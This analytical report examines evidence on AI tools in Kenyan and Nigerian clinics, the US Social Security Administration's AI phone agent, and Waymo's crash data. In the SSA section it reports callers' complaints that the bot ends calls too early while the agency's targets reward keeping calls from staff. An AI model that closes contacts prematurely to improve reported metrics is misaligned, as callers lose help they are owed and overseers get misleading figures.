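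Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial and works at the health charity PATH, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That number fits deaths and admissions better, for which the formula gives 110,000 people in total before allowing for clustering. Detecting a one-quarter cut in treatment failures would take 22,000 people, or about 32,000 with the trial's allowance for clustering.

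### No benefit, or a benefit too small to see

The trial's summary states that AI assistance "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims go beyond the evidence. A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, as Altman and Bland (1995) warned in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary significance test can never provide evidence for no effect, only against it. To argue that a treatment has no useful effect, researchers can choose the smallest benefit that would matter and check whether the confidence interval excludes it.

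The AI Consult trial is good evidence against a halving of failures, because the interval for the odds ratio starts at 0.55. It provides little evidence for or against a cut of a quarter or a tenth, since both lie well inside the interval. Agweyu and colleagues accept this in their discussion, giving a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

The trial could also have missed an effect as large as its best estimate, a 23% reduction in the odds of failure. Judging by the width of the interval, it had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant result if the true reduction were that size. It had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 38%.

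The safety results are also inconclusive. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in serious harm to almost a doubling. Independent reviewers found no case that AI had caused, which is somewhat reassuring, but Agweyu and colleagues say that the lack of a difference does not prove the tool is equally safe.

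AI Consult seems somewhat more likely to have helped patients' recovery slightly than not at all. The adjusted estimate favours AI, and the first study found fewer errors in the decisions that ought to affect recovery. There is still a reasonable case that AI Consult made no difference to recovery. Officers followed few red alerts in full and prescribed for fever as before, most of their patients would have got better whatever they did, and the better notes could be largely the AI's own wording. A 23% reduction would be surprising, because treatment errors fell by only 13%.

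Some benefits would not show up in this outcome. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold would probably have cleared up and he would have counted as a success at 14 days. High blood pressure does damage over years. For conditions like these, the accuracy of officers' diagnoses is a better measure than how patients felt two weeks later.

A clinic manager may not need to know which reading is right. At 4 cents a patient in model fees, preventing one failure in every 1,000 visits would cost $40 per failure. The trial couldn't have detected an effect that small. Staff time matters more. The typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups in the trial, but in the first study officers with AI took 16 minutes and those without it took 13. In a crowded clinic, three extra minutes per patient could mean some people don't get seen.

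A government deciding whether to pay for the tool nationally would want a better answer. A trial could provide one without following 100,000 people if it enrolled only patients whose temperature, pulse or breathing was abnormal on arrival. If treatment failed for 8% of them and AI cut that to 6%, about 2,500 patients per group would be enough, or 3,800 with the same allowance for clustering. Researchers shouldn't select patients by whether they triggered a red alert, because officers who use the tool learn to avoid red alerts in easy cases, and the remaining red-alert patients in the AI group would be harder to treat.

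## An AI adviser in Nigerian clinics judged four ways

Kenyan clinical officers who used an AI adviser wrote notes that reviewers preferred, but Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in how often treatment failed. Reviewers who never meet the patients may have trouble telling better care from better notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar adviser at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where a physician also examined every patient.

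### Two plans for each patient

The health workers in the study had a three-year diploma in community health. After seeing a patient, a worker wrote a plan with a diagnosis, any tests to order and any drugs to prescribe, including drugs to give only if a test came back positive. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker then wrote a revised version. The model was GPT-4, as Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) note in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

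The physician then saw the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, without relying on the worker's plan or the AI's advice. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms. By the next day, the physician had the results and rated the worker's two plans without being told which was the revised one.

Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues explain in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025) that effects on health itself are almost always small, so they compared two plans for the same patient instead. This removes differences between patients, which makes small effects easier to detect.

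The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025, with 21 health workers and eight physicians. For almost four weeks, a software error made physicians always read the original plan first. Physicians were 7 percentage points less likely to rate the plan they read first as the less harmful of the two, so the error would have made revised plans appear to lead by about 10 points when the real difference was about 3. Abaluck and colleagues therefore excluded those weeks from their analysis of the physicians' ratings. That left 491 patients, about 450 of whom had usable ratings.

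### What the health workers thought

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and reported an AI error in only three visits (0.5%). But when they left the study, of the 18 who answered a question about errors, 10 said the AI had made some. Health workers had to write an explanation when they reported an error during a visit, which may have discouraged them from reporting.

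Satisfaction is a weak measure of quality because users can rate only what they notice. A worker who doesn't know the right treatment may not recognise bad advice, and rarely finds out what happened to the patient. The same problem affects *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study in which 29 doctors and medical students used a clinical assistant. It reports a "net promoter score" (the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors) of 81, but only 16 participants completed the final survey. Nobody independently checked whether the assistant's answers were correct.

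User surveys are better for finding out whether a tool is pleasant to use. In Kano, 44% of the workers found the advice too long and wordy, although the model was instructed to be brief.

### What the on-site physicians thought

Physicians found plenty to correct in the original plans, but the AI's advice removed few of the problems.

| Physicians' judgement | Original plan | Change after AI advice |
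|---|---|---|
| Treatment not fully appropriate | 64% | down 0.9 points (could be chance) |
| Missing diagnosis | 43% | no change |
| Missing drug | 38% | down 2.5 points |
| Wrong or unnecessary drug | 21% | up 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | down 2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful, per 100 patients | 8.0 | up 2.2 |

The confidence interval for the first row runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. This rules out an improvement as large as the one in the first Kenyan study, where reviewers of written records found an 8-point fall in treatment errors. However, the two studies used different tools and defined errors differently.

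Physicians expected the original and revised plans to do equal harm in 51% of cases. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often. The AI may have prevented one of the most harmful plans for about one in every 100 patients, but this could also be due to chance.

When physicians guessed which plan was the revised one, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to give better ratings to the plan they believed the AI had influenced. So prejudice against AI doesn't explain the weak results.

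Abaluck and colleagues also compared the workers' plans directly with the physician's plan for the same patient. The share of workers' plans that included a drug the physician had not prescribed was 81% before the AI's advice and 80% after it.

### What the laboratory tests showed

The tests offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. In the table, a needless test is one ordered for a patient who had no relevant symptoms or whose result was negative. (Some negative tests are part of good care, so the aim isn't to have none.)

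| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a known result | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Cases the original plans would have tested | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Cases the revised plans would have tested | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Needless tests in the original plans | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Needless tests in the revised plans | 278 | 38 | 60 |

The AI's advice led workers to order 22 fewer needless malaria tests, but 36 more needless ones for the other two conditions. Across all three conditions, the number of cases they would have tested rose from 19 to 20 out of 79. The advice made no clear difference to whether patients with these conditions would have received the right treatment.

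The extra tests may still be worthwhile. A urine test costs about 50 cents, and one of the 15 extra urine tests ordered found an infection. One in 27 of the extra anaemia tests found a case, whereas the study's own screening found anaemia in about one patient in nine. The AI encouraged more testing without identifying the patients who needed it.

The fall in malaria testing is less certain than it appears in the table. About 16 of the 22 avoided tests came from the first few weeks of the study. Among the 424 patients with results after that, the fall was 1.4 percentage points and could be due to chance.

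### What the academic doctors thought

Three academic doctors with specialist training in family medicine reviewed the records of 59 patients, and two of them rated each case. They favored the revised plans much more clearly than the on-site physicians did for the same patients.

| | Academic doctors: original plan | Academic doctors: change | On-site physicians: original plan | On-site physicians: change |
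|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | down 16 points | 93% | down 4 points |
| Short-term harm | 50% | down 13 points | 91% | down 5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | down 8 points | 47% | down 7 points |

All three falls in the academic doctors' ratings were statistically significant, but none in the physicians' ratings were. The academic doctors also chose the revised plan as the less harmful one more often than the original, by 25 percentage points. The physicians chose the original more often, by 7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

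The researchers chose these 59 patients because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful, or had rated the two plans very differently, so the 16-point improvement can't be applied to all 660 patients. The selection also helps explain why the physicians found errors in 93% of the original plans and the academic doctors in only 63%. When researchers pick cases because one rater was unusually harsh, a second rater will usually be milder.

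The disagreement between the two groups is also less certain than the contrast in statistical significance suggests. Their estimates for errors differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13, assuming the two sets of ratings are independent. They disagree more clearly about which plan was less harmful, where their estimates differ by 32 points, with a margin of about 27.

### How a written record can mislead

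A record can't show what the worker never asked. Suppose a patient with a cough has been losing weight for months, but the worker doesn't ask about weight. The note describes an ordinary cough, and the plan treats one. The plan will look sensible to any reviewer, human or AI, working from the note alone. The AI's advice can therefore make the plan more consistent with the note without making it more suitable for the patient.

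Records also contain things that didn't happen. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits. The observers confirmed only 53% of the recorded physical examinations that they could have seen or heard. The unconfirmed examinations were mostly those less relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary problems, observers failed to confirm 5% of the recorded examinations of those areas, but 82% of recorded ear, nose and throat examinations. A reviewer who rewards thorough notes would credit many examinations that never took place.

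*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared the notes from 49 visits to American veterans' clinics with recordings of those visits. Only 15 of the notes covered the medical issues patients had raised, and nearly half referred to something the reviewers couldn't find in the transcript. Yet the notes averaged at least 4 out of 5 on six of the seven qualities reviewers scored, including how organised and easy to understand they were. AI could raise such scores without changing care, as it may have done in the Kenyan trial.

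*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, another Nigerian study, made a text-only comparison that favoured ChatGPT. Reviewers rated health workers' written answers to patients' questions as more accurate, empathetic and trustworthy when ChatGPT had helped write them. This is good evidence that ChatGPT improves written answers, but a clinic visit also depends on what the worker asks and notices.

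These problems only partly explain the results in Kano. The academic doctors also had the physician's notes and the test results, so they could see some of what the worker had missed. The physicians read the same revised text, so better wording could explain the disagreement only if it swayed the academic doctors, who hadn't met the patient, more than the physicians, who had.

Abaluck and colleagues also had GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, rate the plans for about 450 patients for harm. Its ratings showed no significant improvement either, but it rated 96% of the original plans harmful in the short term, which is too harsh to be much use. So reviews based on records don't always favour AI-assisted work, and the choice of patients may matter as much as the choice of reviewer.

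One way to check records is to send in actors who pose as patients and note what clinicians do. *Vignette Research Methodology* describes a comparison with such actors in which written test cases measured the quality of care more accurately than chart reviews did. The actors can also help improve care. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, the odds that clinicians recorded something they hadn't done were 26% lower after feedback from such visits.

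### Whether the academic doctors were right about blood pressure

Abaluck and colleagues offer another explanation, that the academic doctors may have been better judges of future risk. When the researchers read the cases, the disagreement seemed to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often led workers to act on it, and the academic doctors gave this more credit than the physicians did.

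The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the danger better. Or the physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore leg would take blood pressure tablets for years.

The AI's instructions listed clinic guidelines, including one to address high blood pressure only when there were signs of severe heart disease, because it was "a low priority". The AI didn't always follow this one. In the example that Abaluck and colleagues reproduce, the patient had a joint problem and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the AI's first recommendation was to measure the pressure again and treat it if it stayed high. If the physicians shared the clinic's priorities, they would have given such advice little credit.

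The academic doctors have a good case if these patients' blood pressure was persistently high. But a single high reading doesn't establish that, and according to the instructions, vital signs were difficult to measure accurately at the clinic. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow these patients for months and see whether the advice lowered their blood pressure.

### How well the workers filtered the advice

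Many AI services rely on a person to approve what the AI proposes. The health workers had been trained to treat the AI's advice as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. They followed about a third of it, which may reflect careful selection.

Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the AI adviser's recommendations by whether they would bring a worker's plan closer to the physician's. The adviser made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away and the rest were unclear. Of the recommendations that workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer, only slightly more than if they had chosen at random.

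The average hides differences between types of advice. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
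| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

Workers were reasonably good at judging advice about drugs and what to tell patients. They were poor at judging advice about tests, which fits the laboratory results. They also seldom followed suggestions about the patient's history or examination, though these made up more than a third of the helpful recommendations.

The workers rejected good advice almost as readily as bad. Per patient, they accepted 0.74 recommendations that brought the plan closer to the physician's and 0.44 that moved it further away, a net gain of 0.30. If they had accepted every recommendation, the net gain would have been 0.66. That doesn't mean they should have accepted them all, because the count gives equal weight to a dangerous drug and an unnecessary test.

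Workers could also misapply good advice. In one case, the AI told a worker to wait for a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug, and the patient did have malaria.

Better filtering would have had limited benefit. In a preliminary analysis, Sautmann and colleagues counted 3.7 differences per patient between the worker's plan and the physician's, and the AI had made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10% of them. The workers' incomplete notes were part of the reason. When the researchers gave the model the physician's account of the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the worker's, its test recommendations improved, but it still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient.

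More highly trained people can also struggle to filter AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a better overall result, with 46 physicians raising their accuracy on test questions from 71% to 83% when helped by a language model. But when the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians accepted correct advice more often (77% of the time instead of 34%) and resisted wrong advice much less often (35% instead of 92%). The citations made physicians trust the model more without helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice. That is fine while the AI is usually right,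 but a physician's approval provides little protection when it is wrong.

### The physician as a yardstick

The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard. Physicians ordered far fewer needless tests than the health workers did, but they would have tested only 16 of the 79 cases of malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, compared with 19 in the workers' original plans. If the AI correctly suggested an anaemia test that the physician hadn't ordered, the comparison would count the suggestion as making the plan worse. However, the academic doctors found serious errors in the physicians' care for only two of the 59 patients they reviewed.

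The setting may have made the AI look better or worse than it would elsewhere. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and these workers were better trained than average. They also said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many cases were harder than the ones they normally handle alone.

Since nobody carried out the workers' plans, the study can't show whether the AI's advice would have helped or harmed patients. The workers also knew their plans wouldn't be used, and faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular drug. In the version published by the World Bank, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That seems reasonable for the tool they tested, but GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a newer one might give much better advice.

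## The US Social Security Administration's AI telephone agent

In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, a health worker read the AI's advice before it could affect a patient. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits to about 75 million Americans, uses an AI agent that speaks to callers directly.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced the agent on its national phone line in April 2025, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, an American organisation for older people. Callers hear "How can I help you today?" and can say "agent" to ask for a person. In June 2025, SSA said that callers could, without speaking to staff, confirm their benefits, change their address, check on a claim, request forms or a new Medicare card, and get answers to common questions. The AI agent doesn't decide who gets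 benefits.

An SSA spokesman said in an article carried by Government Executive (2025) that the agent matches a caller's words to frequently asked questions and doesn't write its own answers. AARP, however, describes it as generative AI. Former officials told KFF Health News, in *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that SSA had tested such a bot under the previous administration but judged that it wasn't ready. A legal aid lawyer told AARP about a client who asked about a disputed overpayment and heard about railway pensions, but she also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

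### How many calls the AI takes

*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives SSA's latest figure, 40% of calls in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). This figure covers call routing and voice recognition in general, not just the AI agent, and it is unclear whether it is a share of all calls or only of those SSA served.

The table combines figures the Social Security Administration sent to Congress in 2026 with figures from a 2025 audit by its Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*. The May to September row comes from subtraction. "Served" means staff or automation handled the call.

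| Period | Calls received | Handled by automation | Share of calls received | Share of calls served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 – April 2024 | 48.2 million | 6.7 million | 14% | 29% |
| October 2024 – April 2025 | 58.8 million | 24.7 million | 42% | 59% |
| May – September 2025 | 34.7 million | 10.0 million | 29% | 39% |
| October 2025 – April 2026 | 48.3 million | 13.2 million | 27% | 37% |

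The 40% is probably a share of calls served. As a share of all calls, automation's part was nearer 30%.

Automation's share fell sharply after April 2025, just as SSA introduced the AI agent. One likely reason is that SSA corrected its counting that month. It had been counting responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then an office address in the same call was counted twice. The auditors accepted the figures from May onwards but didn't say whether SSA had revised the earlier ones. The types of calls may also have changed, because a new law affecting 3.2 million people's benefits had led many people to call early in the year.

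KFF Health News reported in 2025 that the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls. Most of the calls counted in that figure must have been made before the bot launched, when callers used older automated menus.

The 2024 baseline is also uncertain. The auditors reported that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024, but they did not check the 2024 data. Their figure would make the following year's 2.9 million a month a tenfold rise. SSA's table for Congress implies almost a million a month in 2024.

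### What "handled" and "served" count

SSA counts a call as handled by automation if the caller gets at least one response or completes a task, and doesn't go on to a staff member. It counts a caller as having abandoned the automated system only if the caller got no response and completed no task, which was the case for 3.8 million callers between May and September 2025. Under these definitions, someone who asks a question, hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up would seem to count as handled.

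The number of calls handled is therefore a coverage measure, like India's count of births in health facilities. It shows that the service reached somebody, but not whether it helped. It isn't a very good coverage measure, since it counts calls rather than people. SSA's "total customers served" has the same problem.

| Figure | Callbacks from staff | Abandoned calls | Repeat calls |
|---|---|---|---|
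| Calls handled by automation | Not included | Excluded only if the caller got no response and completed no task | Each one counts again |
| Total customers served | Count as served if staff reach the caller | Not served | Each one served counts as another customer |
| Average speed of answer | Zero minutes if the caller accepts the first offer | Excluded | Only the waits on successful calls count |

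SSA has also strengthened its description of one figure. It announced in *Social Security Achieves Key Milestones in Customer Service Transformation* (July 2025) that 90% of the calls it handled were "served" by self-service or callbacks. By January 2026, it was describing 90% of calls as "resolved" in these ways.

The audit shows roughly where the 90% figure comes from. In fiscal 2025, SSA served 67.8 million calls. Automation handled 34.7 million of them and staff returned 23.8 million, together 86% of the total. In the other 14%, callers stayed on hold until someone answered. The 90% figure therefore means that few of the people SSA served had stayed on hold, and it does not measure whether SSA resolved their problems.

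### Average speed of answer

SSA's main measure of waiting is the average speed of answer. If the expected wait is over five minutes, SSA offers to call back and counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes.

In fiscal 2025, 9.3 million callers held for a person, for an average of 59 minutes according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Another 23.8 million got callbacks. If all of the callbacks count as zero, the average is:

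(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

That is close to the 15 minutes SSA reported. But callbacks took an average of 109 minutes to arrive. If those waits are counted as 109 minutes instead of zero, the average time to reach a person was about 95 minutes. This figure overstates the burden somewhat, because people can do other things while they wait for a callback.

Callers who give up aren't counted. There were 21.3 million abandoned calls that year, including callbacks that people missed and callbacks that SSA cancelled because staff hadn't made them by the end of the day. Luhby reported in *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes* that one man in Maine spent about six hours trying to get through and requested a callback that never came.

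The average speed of answer can improve when callers can't get through. It fell from 26 minutes in February 2025 to 20 in March, but in March 29% of attempts to reach staff got a busy message, and the average left those attempts out. Staff and automation also served more callers in March than in February, so some of the improvement may have been real.

In August 2026 the Social Security Administration announced an average wait of 0.6 minutes for July. The average could be this low because staff were answering almost immediately and hardly anyone needed a callback, or because most callers were still taking callbacks and counting as zero. The announcement doesn't include the number of callbacks, which would show which explanation is right.

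The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. SSA has compared recent figures with 42 minutes (the worst month of fiscal 2024), 34 minutes (that year's first seven months) and 28 minutes (the full year). The fairest comparison is between full years, and the improvement is still large, from 28 minutes to 5.6, or 80%.

### The figures SSA stopped publishing

In March 2025 SSA began publishing average hold and callback times, and in April it added live figures that updated every two minutes. In June it replaced the live waiting times with the share of calls handled by automation, according to The Washington Post's *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics* (2025), though the auditors date the removal to July. A spokesperson said the new figures would "better reflect the real experiences" of the public. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told Congress that the waiting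 times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling.

Luhby found that for a while the new page gave an average speed of answer of 18.5 minutes, even though a chart just below it showed that fewer than half of calls were answered within two hours. SSA revised the page again in August, adding the number of calls handled by staff but not the hold or callback times.

The inspector general's audit provided those times for fiscal 2025. The auditors recalculated SSA's published figures from its call data and found them accurate. SSA announced this in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had requested the audit, said true waits were more than three times what Bisignano had claimed. The audit supports both SSA's arithmetic and the complaint that its chosen average doesn't show most of the waiting.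 SSA again left hold and callback times for the national line out of its 2026 table for Congress.

### Shorter waits as a benefit

SSA argues that it has saved the public a great deal of time, and shorter waits are worth having whatever happens on the call. Many callers are old or disabled, and an hour on hold is a cost even if the call ends well. By any of the audit's measures, waits fell a lot during 2025:

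| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average time on hold for callers who held | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned while waiting for staff | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

January was the worst month of the year, so the table makes the trend look better than it was. But from October 2025 to April 2026, staff on the national line also answered 40% more calls than in the same months two years earlier, although almost the same number of calls came in.

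It is harder to tell how much the AI contributed. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when SSA assigned about 1,000 field office workers a day to the national line. Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that such moves only shift the delays elsewhere. SSA's own table partly supports them. Staff answered 20% fewer calls to field offices than two years earlier, so the total number of calls answered by staff on both kinds of line rose by 12%, not 40%. But the average wait for visitors to field offices fell from 30 minutes to 21.

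SSA claimed in August 2026 to have saved the public nearly 50 million hours, but didn't explain how it calculated this. Its published waiting times account for less than half of that total. At the rate of the year's first seven months, staff on the national line would answer about 33 million calls in ten months. Saving 28 minutes on each call would save 15 million hours, and saving 9 minutes for each of 25 million field office visitors would add about 4 million. The rest might come from faster callbacks or from people using the website, but SSA hasn't published the figures needed to check.

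### A contact closed and a problem solved

An immediate answer helps callers only if it is useful. In an invented example, 100 people call the line, and the system marks 45 of the calls as handled by AI. Within a week, 15 of those 45 people call again about the same matter. The AI's reported share is 45%, but it resolved at most 30 of the calls.

The second calls also raise the total. If the AI handles all 15 of them too, the log will contain 60 handled calls from the same 45 people.

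Thirty is an upper limit, because some of the people who didn't call back may have given up, gone to a field office or believed a wrong answer. When AARP made about 25 test calls, the bot sometimes couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. If a widow hung up after such a call and never applied for the money she was owed, her call would look like a success in the log. The test was too small and informal to show how often this happens.

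Three kinds of evidence would show more directly whether callers got what they needed. The first is how often callers contact SSA again about the same matter, whether by phone, online or in person. SSA does not publish this rate for its automated calls.

Another is whether people end up with the correct benefit. SSA's reported accuracy rate for overpayments in fiscal 2024 was 99.9% for retirement and survivors' benefits and 90% for Supplemental Security Income, which goes to poor people who are old or disabled. But SSA doesn't link these rates to phone calls, and a measure of overpayments doesn't count people who got too little or never applied.

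Independent phone interviews with callers after their calls would give the most direct evidence, but none have been published for the AI agent. The closest available evidence is SSA's own survey, in which 87% of respondents said SSA had resolved their issue on the first contact, but SSA sends it only to people who spoke to staff. People who dealt only with automation can comment through a form on the website. SSA told the auditors that it reviews transcripts of automated calls to find problems, but it has published no error rate.

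Meanwhile, SSA's targets reward ending calls. The only phone service target in its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* is to cut the average speed of answer to 6 minutes in fiscal 2026 and 3 in 2027. The same report credits the AI phone system with better "call containment", which means keeping calls from reaching staff. A bot that hung up on people too early would improve both measures. Callers have complained that the bot does this, and in a June 2025 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), four senators asked SSA how the bot determines that it has answered a question before it ends the call. The later audit doesn't explain how the bot determines this.

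A follow-up survey would need far fewer people than the Kenyan trial did, because unresolved calls are probably much more common than failed treatments. Interviewing about 1,100 randomly chosen callers would be enough to estimate the share of calls resolved to within 3 percentage points. The main difficulty would be getting people to answer, since those who had given up on SSA might ignore a call from it. For some requests, SSA could instead check its own records to see whether the caller's address had changed or the new Medicare card had gone out.

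## Driverless taxis: from counting human takeovers to counting crashes

The Social Security Administration publishes almost nothing about what happened to callers after its AI agent dealt with them. Much fuller outcome data exist for driverless taxis, because American regulators require their operators to report crashes. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, according to its website.

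Before driverless cars had driven enough miles to give meaningful crash rates, the best-known public measure was how often a human had to take over from the software.

### Counting takeovers

Companies that test self-driving cars in California usually begin with a safety driver at the wheel. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required them to report their test mileage and number of "disengagements" every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as the self-driving mode switching off because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take control immediately.

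People used the reports to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the delivery and robotaxi company Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. The rate tripled, from about 0.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Worse software could explain the rise, but so could a move to harder streets or more cautious drivers.

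Companies also had a lot of leeway in what they reported, as Techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* noted. They had to judge whether safety "required" a takeover, so one company could leave out a precautionary takeover that another would report. Official descriptions of the reporting requirement also differ. The definition above covers failures and safety problems, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

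A company could also improve its disengagement rate by driving easier miles. In the parts of San Francisco that Waymo serves, human drivers have injury crashes nearly three times as often as in the parts of Los Angeles it serves. A company that moved its test cars from San Francisco to Los Angeles would probably report fewer disengagements with the same software.

The measure also made companies look better when their drivers held back from taking over. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 10,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever the car gets close to a cyclist, and they do so 20 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a collision is imminent, and they take over twice. The second company's takeover rate is one-tenth of the first's, even though its testing is more dangerous.

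California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) says the reports were never designed to compare companies. They also left out commercial services. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025, but its paid service there carried more than a million passengers in September alone.

### What California requires now

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that replace disengagement reports with several other kinds of data. "Deployment" in the table means commercial operation.

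| What companies must report | What counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the car from driving reliably and the test driver takes over | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed drops by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with braking above a set force for half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
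| Crashes | The same reports that companies send to the federal regulator | Testing and deployment |
| Miles driven | All miles on public roads | Testing and deployment |
| Police notices | An officer sees a driverless car break a traffic law | Testing and deployment |

Police could start issuing the notices on 1 July 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment While Imposing Significant* (2026). The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, hours or area. Under the old rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did.

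The DMV dropped disengagements because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". System failures are a narrower version of the same measure, and the count still depends partly on when a driver decides to take over. Immobilisations are harder to hide and work as a balancing measure for crashes, since a car that stops in every doubtful situation will seldom hit anything but may block an ambulance. Companies must report how long each car was stopped and whether it obstructed emergency vehicles. Until now, the DMV had learned of such incidents only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

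### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Since 2021, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required operators of driverless cars to report crashes. They must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury or property damage, however slight. When a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The agency opened an investigation based on that one crash.

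Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used these reports to compare the company's crash rate with that of human drivers in two peer-reviewed studies in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

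The company now updates the comparison on its website using the same methods. The table shows the figures to June 2026. Waymo's counts are calculated from its published percentages, and the intervals with the standard formula for rare events, treating the human rates as exact.

| Crashes involving | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
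| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | about 93 | 7 | 93% (85% to 97%) |

These include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

The "expected" column depends on how the researchers built the human benchmark. They started with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

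They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

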